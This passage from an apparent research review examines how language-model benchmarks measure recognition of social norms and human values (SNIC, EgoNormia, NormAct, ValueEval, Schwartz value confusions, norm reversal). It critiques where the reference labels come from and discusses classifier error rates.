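*Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026) uses ambiguous requests to a robot. For example, somebody asks for "the mug" when there is one clean mug and two dirty ones. A person serving drinks presumably wants the clean one, and a person washing up wants a dirty one. The researchers wrote 120 scenes like this and asked 210 people which object the speaker meant. They kept the 51 scenes in which the expected object won or tied the vote, and used templates to turn these into 9,000 variations. They call the dataset SNIC (Situated Norms in Context).

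GPT-4.1 chose the expected object 57.0 per cent of the time when given only the description. Adding a version of the scene in formal logic, which left no doubt about which objects were present, raised this only to 59.6 per cent. Adding a list of the norms as well raised it to 99.6 per cent. The average scores across all 12 models, calculated from the individual results, were 45.0, 43.6 and 70.5 per cent in the same three conditions.

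Abrams and colleagues take this as evidence that language models have a weak grasp of unstated norms but can follow them when told. The second claim is well supported, at least for the stronger models, but there is another possible explanation for the first. The list contained the very rules used to build the scenes, so it was close to an answer key, and a model without it might choose a different object for a sensible reason. People also chose other objects. In the 51 selected scenes, they chose only the expected object in 230 of 460 responses, and chose it along with others in another 156. The 11 models tested scored between 39 and 69 per cent on the same scenes. The figures for people and models aren't strictly comparable, because people could select several objects, but they suggest that 100 per cent is the wrong standard for the models.

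*EGONORMIA* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses video instead of written scenes. Its 1,853 questions concern clips filmed from a participant's point of view. The model chooses the most appropriate next action from five options and then the best justification. Choosing the justification is fairly close to naming a principle. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in the mud, and keeping a safe distance conflicts with helping. The table gives the percentage of questions for which a model got both the action and the justification right.

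| Model | Question only | With a text description | With the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.7 | 21.0 | 39.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.2 | 30.7 | 45.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.1 | not reported | 53.7 |
| o3-mini | 15.0 | 41.5 | not reported |

People scored 92.4 per cent, and always choosing the same option would score 25.3 per cent. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

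The video raised GPT-4o's score by 22 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by nearly 32. These gains are large partly because the researchers had removed questions that a language model could answer without the video. The comic still has its self-explanatory captions, so the average gain from seeing the scene should be smaller there.

A text description helped GPT-4o by only 3 points but helped o3-mini, a model trained to reason step by step, by more than 26. Rezaei and colleagues argue that language is fundamentally limited in conveying things like spatial relationships and visible emotions. They may be right, but Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote all the descriptions and may have left out something important. The large difference between the two models' gains also suggests that a written scene mainly helps models that can infer what follows from it. Fine-tuned BERT is much weaker than either at understanding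 text.

The researchers examined the models' answers to 100 of the questions and attributed over 70 per cent of the errors to poor judgement about norms and under 25 per cent to misperceiving the scene.

*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines this gap more closely, using 550 computer-generated scenes. Each gives an AI planner a first-person picture and an everyday goal that it can reach acceptably or unacceptably. To reach a place across the road, for example, it can use the crossing or walk through the traffic. Three recent models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro) reached the goal in 67.4 per cent of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7 per cent. Reminding them of the general category, such as traffic rules, raised compliance to 43.9 per cent, and giving them the exact rule raised it to 63.8 per cent.

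The researchers then gave Gemini 3 Pro several other kinds of help:

| Help given to Gemini 3 Pro | Followed the norm | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | 77.6% |
| Five general norms retrieved from a database | 24.5% | 83.6% |
| A written description of the relevant parts of the scene | 67.1% | 67.5% |
| The exact rule | 70.4% | 74.9% |

The description stated no norm, recommended no action and added no information the planner lacked, yet it worked almost as well as stating the rule. Zhao and colleagues conclude that finding the relevant evidence in a scene is harder for the planner than recalling general norms.

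This result is persuasive, but a person wrote each description and had to decide which facts were relevant, and that decision is a large part of recognising the norm. A description of the salad bar that mentions only the crutches almost gives the answer away. The comic's workers were asked for as much detail as possible, so the model still has to pick out the relevant facts from their descriptions.

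These results differ from SNIC's, where a more precise scene hardly helped and a list of norms helped a lot. SNIC's scenes are short lists of objects, with little to search through, and its norms were the ones that decided the answer. NormAct's pictures contain much more, and nobody had checked that the five retrieved norms were relevant. In both tests, models improved most when somebody had already picked out the information that mattered.

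### Scenes as text and as pictures

The comic's scenes began as pictures, so it matters whether a model can get as much information from a picture as from text. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026) tested this with 30 short stories about five norms, such as knocking before entering and not littering. GPT-4o wrote the stories and drew a four-panel comic strip for each. Five models answered eight questions about every story and every strip, including what the norm was, whether someone broke it and whether anyone praised or scolded them.

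GPT-4o answered 237 of the 240 questions correctly from the text (98.75 per cent) and 222 from the images (92.5 per cent). All five models together averaged 95.3 per cent from the text and 83.6 per cent from the images. GPT-4o had also drawn the images, which could have given it an advantage, but it still came first when the researchers repeated the test with littering strips made by a different image generator.

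The drawings probably account for part of the gap. A story can state that James "offers a meaningful gesture of praise", while a strip has to show a gesture that readers will recognise as praise. Chowdhury and colleagues suspect that their strips about offering a seat were unclear. An outside reader who checked the knocking scenario agreed with all 48 reference answers for the stories and 46 for the strips.

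This doesn't clearly support describing the comic to GPT-4o in words, as the 2025 team did. Chowdhury and colleagues turned texts into pictures, so any detail lost in the conversion was missing from the pictures. For *Goofus and Gallant*, a crowd worker described the scene the artist had drawn, so it is the text that may be missing detail.

### The verdict as an input

Compliance information implies that some principle is at stake and shows whether the action complies with it. Outside a comic strip that exists to teach manners, a model can't take either for granted. For example, about half of the sentences in Yeste and Rosso's political texts express no value.

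The verdict can also affect which principle fits. For the caption "He tells the teacher who broke the window", the principle is probably honesty if the verdict is "followed", but it might be loyalty or minding one's own business if the verdict is "violated". The verdict makes little difference for the caption about studying.

Nobody has measured how much the classifiers rely on the verdict ("followed" or "violated"). Both versions in the 2025 comparison and the 2022 networks received it, and neither paper reports a run without it. Retraining the 2025 classifier on the caption alone would show how much its accuracy depends on the verdict. A quicker check would be to swap the two verdicts in the test inputs and count how many answers change. If hardly any did, the classifier would be ignoring the verdict. GPT-4o also had the verdict when it chose the reference labels, so the team would need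 to repeat the labelling without it to see whether the labels depend on it.

Outside the comic, a system would have to predict the verdict first. The best acceptability classifier in the 2025 paper was right about 94 per cent of the time and the principle classifier about 53 per cent. If their errors are independent, the share of cases in which both are right is:

0.94 × 0.53 ≈ 0.50

The assumption of independence hardly matters here. The share cannot exceed the lower of the two accuracies or fall below their sum minus one, so it must lie between 47 and 53 per cent.

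But the 94 per cent comes from the full text collection. This table repeats the calculation with the lower scores from the smaller set with pictures, which is where the principle panels come from.

| Compliance classifier | Its accuracy | Both right, if errors are independent | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, full collection | 94.1% | 50% | 47–53% |
| Text and picture, smaller set | 76.8% | 41% | 30–53% |
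| Text, smaller set | 72.9% | 39% | 26–53% |

With the weaker classifiers, the true share depends heavily on whether the two models fail on the same panels. They might, because a sentence that contains two acts, like the confession about the camera, is hard for both. If they do, the true share would be nearer the top of the range.

A score for principles alone would also miss some of the harm from a wrong verdict. If the system wrongly classifies the behaviour of the boy with his books as a violation, the principle classifier may still output "be responsible". That output would count as correct, but the combined result would tell the user that the boy was irresponsible to study.

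### Naming the principle before the verdict

In online moderation, the removal of a comment is compliance information, since a removed comment presumably broke a rule. In *MoMoE*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2025) used removals on Reddit to build a training set. They gave GPT-4o each removed comment, the comment it replied to and the forum's rules, and asked which rule the removed comment had violated. The team reports 87 per cent accuracy for this labelling. They then sorted the rules by hand into five themes, such as civility and spam.

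As in the comic, the question is worded as if the verdict were correct. Moderators sometimes remove a comment by mistake, or for a reason that isn't in the rules, and a model that has to say which rule the comment broke will probably name one anyway. Reddit's forums at least have written rules, so GPT-4o could choose from the rules that the moderators were supposed to apply.

The finished system does not receive the verdict. For a new comment, one model estimates how relevant each theme is, and a separate small language model for each theme decides whether the comment should go. One way of combining their decisions is a weighted vote:

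score = Σₖ wₖdₖ, and the comment is removed if the score exceeds 0.5

Here wₖ is the weight of theme k, and dₖ is 1 if that theme's model votes for removal and 0 otherwise. Suppose the weights are 0.5 for civility, 0.3 for low effort and 0.2 for spam. If the civility and spam models vote for removal and the low-effort model doesn't, the score is 0.7 and the comment is removed.

This reverses the order of the comic task, because the system estimates which norm is at stake before it judges compliance. It also doesn't have to rely on a single theme, which is useful because the model that assigns the themes picked the right one only 62 per cent of the time. On 30 forums absent from the training data, the best version reached an F1 of 0.67 for predicting removal, compared with 0.72 for a variant whose models specialised in particular forums instead of themes. Moderation is a very different task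 from reading a children's comic, but these scores give some idea of how much harder the verdict can be to predict when the examples weren't written to teach it.

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) also leaves the verdict to a second step. The paper examines whether the advice that language models give matches the values they claim to hold. Its tool for finding values in text, ValueJudge, uses two language models. GPT-4.1-mini identifies which of Schwartz's ten basic values are present, then GPT-4.1 marks each of these as encouraged (+1), discouraged (−1) or discussed neutrally (0). Values that the first model didn't find stay blank.

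A text can therefore have no values, or several with different verdicts. The same format would work with principles in place of values, so the boy who broke his father's camera could get +1 for honesty and −1 for taking care of other people's things. The match isn't perfect, because advice can encourage a value without anybody acting on it, but the two-step procedure would work for actions too.

ValueJudge agrees with people less than they agree with one another. Its kappa with human annotators was about 0.62 on 240 examples, while two annotators reached 0.75 on which values were present and 0.81 when the verdicts were included. Rakshit and colleagues call 0.62 substantial agreement, the usual label for a kappa of that size. Mistakes can also build up across steps, because the second model gives no verdict on values the first one misses.

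Using this format for *Goofus and Gallant* would require new labels. The strip already provides one verdict per panel, but giving each of GPT-4o's two principles its own verdict would take 1,638 judgements for the 819 panels. Most would probably match the panel's existing verdict, so the main work would be finding the few panels, like the one with the camera, where the two principles get opposite verdicts.

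## Which principles models confuse

The earlier example of 20 invented panels included a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each reference label and a column for each answer. The cells on its diagonal count correct answers, and every other cell counts one kind of mistake. The model answered "responsible" for two of the four compliance panels, but "compliant" for only one of the 14 responsibility panels.

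These mistakes all lower accuracy equally, but they also skew the totals because they favour some principles over others. The model answered "responsible" 17 times, though only 14 panels had that label. A parent who used it to see what the strip teaches would overestimate responsibility and underestimate obedience and politeness.

Al Nahian and colleagues included a confusion matrix in their 2022 paper and noted that their models had trouble telling cooperation from humility. They think the two occur in similar situations, which is plausible, since a boy who lets a teammate take the shot could be showing either. Merging labels into a shorter list of eight didn't address this, because cooperation and humility remained separate labels. With that list, the text-only network ranked cooperation first for only 5 of the 23 cooperation panels, but second for another 10. It may often have ranked humility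 first instead, but the published accuracies don't show this, and the paper doesn't discuss whether the models more often mistook cooperation for humility or humility for cooperation.

### A thousand texts and ten values

A much larger study, *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026), tested language models on Schwartz's ten basic values instead of principles. It used 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each value, drawn from collections of messages on sensitive topics, messages rated as appropriate or inappropriate, and ethics examples. One text, whose reference label is self-direction, says that people need to study and acquire knowledge on their own.

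Two language models supplied the reference labels. ValueLlama, which specialises in identifying values, labelled the candidate texts, and GPT-4.1-mini labelled 43,165 of them again. The researchers kept only texts on which the two models agreed. Two people then labelled each of the chosen texts independently, from a group of 12 who had a guide with definitions and examples. Each person saw the text and the ten values and had to choose one, without a suggested answer to approve. The published percentages imply these results:

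| People's choices | Texts |
|---|---|
| Both matched the reference label | 611 |
| Exactly one matched it | 339 |
| Neither matched it, but they agreed with each other | 13 |
| Neither matched it, and they disagreed | 37 |

At least one of the two people matched the reference label for 95.0 per cent of the texts, and both did for 61.1 per cent. Two people choosing at random would match it at least once for 19 per cent of the texts, so the labels have good support. But for about a third of the texts, one of them thought another value fitted better.

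The researchers then gave 21 language models the texts and the names of the ten values, without definitions, and asked them to rank the three values that best fit each text. They dropped one model from the main analysis because it gave a usable answer for only 57.7 per cent of the texts. For the other 20, the first answer matched the reference label 68.3 per cent of the time, and one of the three answers matched it 89.2 per cent of the time. Random guessing would match it 10 per cent of the time with one answer and 30 per cent with three.

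The best model, Gemma-4-26B, matched the reference label on 85.9 per cent of first answers, while individual human annotators matched it 78.1 per cent of the time. Language models chose the reference labels, so another language model may be more likely than a person to match them. The higher score therefore doesn't show that Gemma recognises values better than people do. The models the paper names are also fairly small, so their scores are weak evidence of how well the largest current systems would do.

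When a model's first answer was wrong, its second or third answer matched the reference label 67.7 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent if the model had filled those places at random. The models often picked out roughly the right values but ranked them in the wrong order.

### Confusion and habit

A model that defaults to "benevolence" when uncertain will mislabel many universalism texts as benevolence, even if it distinguishes those two values as well as any other pair. Chetvergov and colleagues therefore compared each model's errors with a baseline that preserves its tendency to give some wrong answers more often than others. For each model, they shuffled the wrong answers among the texts it had mislabelled, keeping the number of errors for each reference value and the number of times each wrong answer occurred. They repeated this 10,000 times.

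In this invented example, a model makes ten errors. The figures in brackets are the averages that shuffling would give.

| Reference value | Answered "benevolence" | Answered "conformity" | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | 5 (3) | 0 (2) | 5 |
| Tradition | 1 (3) | 4 (2) | 5 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 10 |

Each expected count is the row total times the column total, divided by ten. The model mislabelled universalism as benevolence five times, but three of those would be expected from how often it predicts "benevolence" overall. It mislabelled tradition as conformity four times, which is twice the expected count and so a stronger sign of a specific confusion.

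In the real data, 50.9 per cent of errors were between neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle, compared with 24.4 per cent under the baseline. Only 6.4 per cent were between opposite values, compared with an expected 10.8 per cent. Of the 90 possible ways to mistake one value for another, eight were more common than the baseline predicted, both overall and consistently across models. Models read tradition as conformity 4.48 times as often as expected, and security as power 4.28 times as often.

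The paper gives the rates in both directions for four pairs:

| Pair | First value read as the second | Second value read as the first |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism, benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Conformity, security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition, conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |
| Stimulation, hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |

Universalism concerns the welfare of everybody and of nature, while benevolence concerns people one is close to. A model that confuses them may treat a demand for equal access as a story about charity. The researchers examined 62 texts on which at least half of the models made the same mistake. In 23 of them, the models confused these two principles. In another 11, they classified conformity as security because they picked up the safe outcome but missed the rule. This second mistake could occur in many of the comic's scenes, such as one where a boy puts on his bicycle helmet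 because his mother told him to.

When ten models make the same mistake on a text, the reference label may be wrong. Restricting the comparison to the 611 texts where both people chose the reference label raised the models' accuracy only from 68.3 to 70.6 per cent, and all eight confusions remained.

The models may nevertheless have had trouble with the names of the values. "Universalism" is a much less familiar word than "hedonism" or "power", and the models chose it in only 5.8 per cent of their answers, although it was correct for 10 per cent of the texts. Unlike the people, the models had no definitions of the values, and Chetvergov and colleagues acknowledge that definitions or examples in the prompt might change the pattern.

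The averages also hide large differences between models. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B read universalism as benevolence in 80 per cent of cases. SOLAR-10.7B read hedonism as stimulation in 71 per cent, while Granite-3.3-8B made the opposite mistake in 66 per cent. The researchers say that models confuse stimulation and hedonism in both directions, but SOLAR alone made about a quarter of the errors in which hedonism was read as stimulation. Models from the same family were not noticeably more alike than models from different families, so a developer would need to test the particular model in use.

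### A distorted profile

Suppose someone writes 100 posts, of which 40 express universalism, 20 benevolence and 40 other values. A program labels the posts and adds up the labels to produce a profile of the writer's values. If it confuses universalism and benevolence at the average rates in the study and makes no other mistakes, it will count:

- universalism: 40 − 0.295 × 40 + 0.029 × 20 = 28.8 posts
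- benevolence: 20 + 0.295 × 40 − 0.029 × 20 = 31.2 posts

The writer mentions universalism twice as often as benevolence, but benevolence comes out slightly ahead in the profile. Collecting more posts wouldn't help, because the proportions would stay the same. Someone who knew both error rates could calculate the true counts, but only if the rates came from the same model and similar texts. With Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, no more than 8 of the 40 universalism posts would have the right label.

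Broader categories would avoid this distortion, since universalism and benevolence both belong to self-transcendence. But neighbouring values can fall into different groups, as when reading security as power moves a text from conservation to self-enhancement. In the study, 55.5 per cent of the errors put a text in the wrong group. Across the texts and models, the errors overstated openness to change by 4.91 percentage points and understated conservation by 3.00 and self-transcendence by 1.78. These figures apply to a collection with equal numbers of texts for each value, and a real person's profile could shift by much more or much less.

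### The texts that were left out

ValueLlama and GPT-4.1-mini gave the same label to only 14,516 of the 43,165 texts that both labelled, or 34 per cent. GPT-4.1-mini assigned no value to about 19 per cent, and a different value from ValueLlama to the remaining 47 per cent. The researchers kept only the texts with matching labels, then mostly took the highest-scoring ones for each value.

Excluding texts that the two models labelled differently was a sensible way to find clear examples, but it makes accuracy on the collection a poor guide to how models would do on ordinary messages. For example, a text that one model labelled universalism and the other labelled benevolence was left out, although other models are likely to confuse such texts too. Models therefore probably confuse neighbouring values more often outside the collection.

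Agreement also doesn't remove mistakes that both labelling models share. If both tend to read universalism as benevolence, the collection will contain some universalism texts labelled as benevolence. A tested model with the same tendency would get credit for the mistake, and a better model would be marked wrong for answering "universalism". This would make the confusion look less one-sided than it is. There can't be many such texts, however, because at least one person supported the reference label for 88 per cent or more of the texts under every value.

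The filter also makes it harder to compare values. The researchers chose 100 security texts from 4,136 on which the models agreed, but 100 benevolence texts from only 425. The security texts should therefore be clearer examples. Even so, the models recognised benevolence more often than any other value (81.8 per cent of the time), so the size of the pool can't be the main reason for the differences. Asking people to label a random sample of the discarded texts would better show how much the filter matters.

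### Texts with several values or none

Both the comic and the Russian study assume that each text has a main principle or value. Work on natural text usually allows several values or none (multi-label classification). The classifier gives each value its own probability and outputs all those above a cut-off. If it gives tradition 0.61 and conformity 0.30, a cut-off of 0.26 produces both labels, 0.5 produces only tradition, and 0.7 produces none.

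Much of this work began with ValueEval, a competition in which teams built systems to detect values in the same texts. *SemEval-2023 Task 4* (Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues, 2023) reports that 39 teams entered the 2023 edition. Teams used the enlarged collection of arguments that Mirzakhmedova and colleagues had assembled, which has 20 value categories. One argument opposes a ban on whaling because whaling is part of many cultures, and is labelled with tradition and interpersonal conformity.

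*Adam-Smith at SemEval-2023 Task 4* (Schroter, Dementieva and Groh, 2023) describes the winning system, which averaged the probabilities from 12 fine-tuned models and applied a single cut-off of 0.26. The table shows F1 scores for this system and two simple baselines on the main test and on two sets of unfamiliar texts.

| System | Main test | Islamic religious texts | *New York Times* texts on COVID-19 |
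|---|---|---|---|
| Winning system | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| BERT | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Every value for every argument | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

On the newspaper texts, the 12 models were hardly better than BERT. After the competition, Schroter and colleagues found that a single model scored 0.55 on the main test and 0.37 on the newspaper texts. Compared with that single model, the 12 models together did only slightly better on the main test, which they won, and worse on the unfamiliar newspaper texts.

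Some values were much easier to find than others. Across all the teams, the best F1 was 0.87 for protecting nature but only 0.39 for stimulation, hedonism, humility and face (protecting one's public image). The winning team noticed that its system tended to do better on values with more training examples.

For 2024, the organisers moved from arguments to news articles and political manifestos. *Human Value Detection (ValueEval)* (Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of 74,231 sentences from 2,648 of these texts in nine languages. Systems had to identify which of 19 values each sentence referred to. Touché's *Human Value Detection 2024* (2024) lists a separate task, deciding whether the sentence presents the value as attained or constrained. This label is similar to the comic's compliance information, except that the system has to predict it. The best official score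 for detecting values in the English version was a macro-F1 of about 0.28.

### Single sentences in 2026

The 2026 studies by Yeste and Rosso, like their comparison of added context, use the English version of these sentences, most of it machine-translated. Only 6 per cent of the test sentences express more than one value. In *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, Yeste and Rosso first trained a model to detect whether a sentence expresses any value. Its F1 was about 0.73, and they conclude that models can learn this reliably. However, a program that always answers yes would have an F1 of 0.67, because 50.8 per cent of the test sentences express a value. The model improves on that by only about 0.06, so its score makes the task look easier than it is.

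For naming the values, the most effective change was also one of the cheapest:

| Method | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa, cut-off 0.5 | 0.282 |
| The same model, cut-off chosen on validation data | 0.315 |
| With a dictionary of moral terms | 0.316 |
| With the dictionary and a first step that filters out sentences | 0.302 |
| Three DeBERTa models combined | 0.332 |
| Best combination of small general-purpose language models | 0.277 |

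Lowering the cut-off to about 0.3 raised the score by 0.033 without retraining, because the model seldom gives a rare value a probability above 0.5. The score dropped with the filter, which discards sentences that seem to contain no value, so any values it wrongly discards cannot be recovered. The filtered version was also trained on fewer sentences, which may explain part of the drop.

Rare values were generally harder to detect, but vocabulary also mattered. Protecting nature appears in only 2.0 per cent of the test sentences, yet it had the highest F1, 0.578, presumably because words such as "climate" and "conservation" make it easy to identify. Independence of action appears in 3.5 per cent and scored only 0.218. More examples might help with humility, which appears in 0.2 per cent of sentences and scored 0.021, but they would probably help less with independence of action, which people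 express in many different ways.

A confusion matrix is harder to construct when a sentence can have several labels or none, because a missed value can't be matched to a single wrong answer. Yeste and Rosso paired every value the system missed in a sentence with every value it wrongly added. The raw counts showed no clear link with distance on Schwartz's circle, since common values appear in most errors wherever they are on the circle. After adjusting for this, they found more confusion between values closer together, with a correlation of −0.18 between confusion and distance.

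This supports the Russian study's finding about neighbours, but the effect is modest. It doesn't test the finding about direction, because Yeste and Rosso added the two directions of each confusion together.

### Adding Schwartz's circle to the classifier

If the errors partly follow the circle, building it into the classifier might prevent some of them. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?*, tried using the broad groups as a filter. One model decides which groups a sentence belongs to, and a second model may only choose values from those groups. This didn't consistently help, for much the same reason as the filter for sentences without values. Adjusting the cut-offs was again more useful, and raised macro-F1 from 0.41 to 0.57 for one pair of broad categories, values focused on society and values focused on the person.

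Yeste and Rosso (2026) tried a gentler method in *Beyond Independent Labels*. They number the 19 values in order round the circle and define the distance between values i and j as:

d(i, j) = (2/19) × min(|i − j|, 19 − |i − j|)

Values one or two steps apart count as neighbours, and values at least eight steps apart count as opposites. The trained classifier stays the same, but a program called a decoder chooses the set of labels with the highest total score:

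score = Σₖ uₖ + 0.1 × (neighbouring pairs) − 0.2 × (opposite pairs)

uₖ = ln(pₖ / (1 − pₖ)) − ln(τₖ / (1 − τₖ))

The sum covers the values in the set. pₖ is the classifier's probability for value k and τₖ is that value's cut-off, so uₖ is positive when pₖ is above τₖ. The reward for neighbours is smaller at two steps than at one.

Suppose the cut-off for a value is 0.30 and the classifier has already given another value a high probability. If the two values are immediate neighbours on the circle and the reward is the full 0.1, the decoder adds the uncertain value when its probability is above about 0.28. If they are opposites, the probability must be above about 0.34. The circle therefore affects only close decisions, and the decoder changed the labels of only 2.45 per cent of the test sentences.

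In one of those sentences, the reference value was dominance, a form of power. The classifier had also found dependability and concern for others, which are on the far side of the circle, and the decoder removed both. But overall macro-F1 rose only from 0.2934 to 0.2943, which could easily be chance. Yeste and Rosso don't present the stable score as a discovery, because they had chosen the decoder's settings so that macro-F1 would not fall much on the validation data.

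They argue that the decoder makes the labels more coherent. They measure coherence by summing the share of wrongly added values that are opposite to the reference values, the share that are neighbours, and the correlation between distance and confusion. The score, where lower is better, fell from 0.563 to 0.548 with Schwartz's circle, but hardly changed with a random circle or with pairings based on how often values occur together. This shows that the order of the values affects the score, but not that the labels are more accurate, because labels score better when they fit the structure that the decoder imposes.

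Nearly all of the improvement came from the correlation, which moved from −0.137 to −0.154. The share of opposites fell only from 50.9 to 50.7 per cent, and the share of neighbours rose slightly. Half is surprisingly high, since each value has only four opposites among the other 18. This may be because the calculation includes sentences with no reference value, where any added value trivially counts as "opposite to every reference value".

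Using the circle during training didn't help either. A penalty for predicting distant values gave a macro-F1 of 0.296 with the true circle and 0.295 with a random one. Giving partial credit for nearby values reduced the score to 0.165. Describing the circle in a prompt for Qwen2.5-72B, a general-purpose language model, gave a macro-F1 of 0.240, compared with 0.243 for a prompt containing only definitions. It also raised the average number of values the model predicted per sentence from 1.07 to 1.5, although the sentences contain only about 0.6.

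## What correct labelling shows about recognising values

Suppose a future classifier named the reference principle for 95 per cent of new panels. It would be tempting to conclude that it recognises responsibility, politeness and the other principles on its list. The reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The model matches the reference labels on new cases.
2. The labels state the principles at stake in those cases.
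3. Matching the labels requires sensitivity to those principles.
4. So the model recognises the principles.

Much research relies on this kind of argument. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate language models' ethical competence. They warn that existing evaluations mainly check whether models match human judgments about carefully chosen scenarios, and that these checks may not test the reasoning that real use requires.

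In a modest sense that experiments can test, a model recognises a principle if its answer changes when the principle at stake changes, and stays the same when only the wording changes. Recognition in this sense doesn't require the model to be conscious or to care about the principle.

The published classifier barely satisfies the first premise. It matched Principle 1 on 52.9 per cent of the test panels, and many of those panels probably had a partner in the training set. The other premises still need testing, because a better model could easily satisfy the first.

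### Whose principles the labels state

GPT-4o chose the comic's reference labels, so a high score might show only that a classifier agrees with GPT-4o. The two models could also agree because both are right. Human reviewers accepted at least one of GPT-4o's labels in 93 per cent of cases, but they had seen its suggestions, which may have influenced them.

To test whether the classifier has learned the principles or GPT-4o's labelling habits, researchers could ask several people to choose principles for the test panels without suggestions. On panels where the people's most common choice differs from GPT-4o's, the classifier's choices would mostly match GPT-4o's if it had learned those habits, but should often match the people's if it had learned the principles.

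Even perfect labels would cover only what one American publisher teaches young children. It seems fair to claim that the model recognises these principles in scenes from childhood, but the score gives little reason to trust it with a workplace dispute or with manners in another country. Researchers would have to test it on such cases.

### Words or principles

A classifier could also match the labels by learning which words go with them. If nearly every caption that mentions a helmet is labelled "caution", the word "helmet" is enough to predict the label. But people rely on words too, and a pretrained model has already learned a good deal about which words have similar meanings. The following captions would help to show whether the classifier's answer depends on the word or on the act. Only the first comes from the strip, and the boy behaves well in all of them.

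| Caption | Change | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gallant does his studying before watching TV | None | Be responsible |
| He leaves the television off until his sums are finished | Wording only | Be responsible |
| He stops his studying to help his sister up | The act | Be helpful |

A model that had merely linked "studying" with responsibility would get the last caption wrong, and might miss the second.

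The fairest way to score such a test is to give credit only when a model gets both members of a pair right. If its accuracy on single captions is A, its accuracy on pairs must lie between 2A − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and A. For the comic classifier, which scored 52.9 per cent, that range is about 6 to 53 per cent, so the published score is a poor guide to how it would do on pairs.

Examples alone can't settle whether a model recognises values. With Delphi, the 2021 model that judges everyday situations, each side could choose the examples that suited it. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) reports that Delphi gave the correct judgment on 92.8 per cent of unseen examples, compared with 60.2 per cent for GPT-3, and describes it as remarkably robust to minimal changes in context. In one of the team's examples, killing a bear is "wrong", but killing a bear to save your child is "okay".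 Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* changed only a price. Delphi labelled spending $15 on your children's Christmas presents "reasonable", labelled both $15,000 and $15 million "okay", and gave a negative judgment only at $15 billion.

### Reversing the norm

In an older study, *Contextualizing Language Models for Norms Diverging from Social Majority*, Kiehne, Kroll and Balke (2022) systematically changed Moral Stories, a dataset in which a model receives a norm and an action and decides whether the action is moral by that norm. They reversed the norms, so that "Not tipping your server is rude" became "You should not tip your server", and swapped the correct answers.

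They took their idea of an opposite from deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. If OB p means that p is obligatory, then:

¬OB p = OP p ∨ IM p

An act that is not obligatory is either optional or impermissible, so "opposite" can mean two things. The researchers built a dataset for each. In the optional version ("It is okay to tip your server"), both actions count as moral.

The next table gives accuracy on the original norms and on their strict opposites. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the smallest share of cases that a model could have judged correctly under both norms, assuming both tests used the same actions.

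| Model and training | Original norms | Opposite norms | Right under both, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, original norms only | 78.0% | 22.1% | 0.1% |
| BERT base, original norms only | 80.7% | 22.2% | 2.9% |
| ALBERT, original norms only | 94.2% | 45.5% | 39.7% |
| DistilBERT, all three versions | 70.0% | 65.1% | 35.1% |
| BERT base, all three versions | 75.4% | 74.0% | 49.4% |
| ALBERT, all three versions | 90.8% | 88.1% | 78.9% |

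A model that ignored whether the norm recommended or condemned the behaviour would give the same answer for a norm and its opposite. If it scored 78.0 per cent on the original norms, it would score 22.0 per cent on the opposites. DistilBERT's scores were almost exactly these, so its 78 per cent is poor evidence that it was applying the norm. ALBERT, a larger relative of BERT, evidently used the norm in many cases, but its score on the opposites was still below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

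Training on all three versions together largely fixed the problem, because a model could no longer do well without using the norm. Models that started from random weights instead of pretrained ones learned nothing useful from the same data and apparently always answered "moral". Pretraining therefore gave the models something they could use to apply unfamiliar norms.

A language model generated the reversed norms, although annotators judged about 95 per cent of a sample of 200 to be correct. Real groups that reject a majority norm seldom simply reverse it. Kiehne and colleagues also say that their method does not guarantee that a model will follow an altered norm. The networks are old and small by present standards, but the experiment would be easy to repeat with the comic's classifier, by training and testing it with swapped labels as well as the usual ones.

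### Evidence for recognition

The best evidence that models have learned a great deal about norms comes from Strimling and colleagues, who had models predict how appropriate Americans find everyday behaviours. Their study avoids several weaknesses of the comic. The participants saw no suggestions from a model, and the researchers did not train the models on the participants' ratings. The models can also rely less on single words to predict the ratings, because the same behaviour appears in every situation, from a bar to a church.

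Each participant rated 50 of the 555 combinations of behaviour and situation from 0 to 9. The researchers asked each model five times to estimate the average American rating for every combination, and averaged its answers. They measured how far each model's estimates and each participant's ratings were from the group's average.

| Model | Average error, in points | Participants with a larger error |
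|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% |

Rounding the estimates to whole numbers, as the participants had to, lowers the last column only slightly, to between 96.0 and 99.6 per cent. GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in the average ratings, and GPT-5's for 91 per cent.

GPT-4.5 outperformed every participant, which is impressive for a program with no experience of buses or job interviews, but not as extraordinary as it sounds. Each person's rating includes personal quirks that disappear in an average. The typical standard error of the average ratings was 0.32, which implies that individual ratings of a combination had a standard deviation of about two points. By a rough calculation that assumes normally distributed errors, averaging the ratings of six to eight people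 would give an error about as small as GPT-4.5's.

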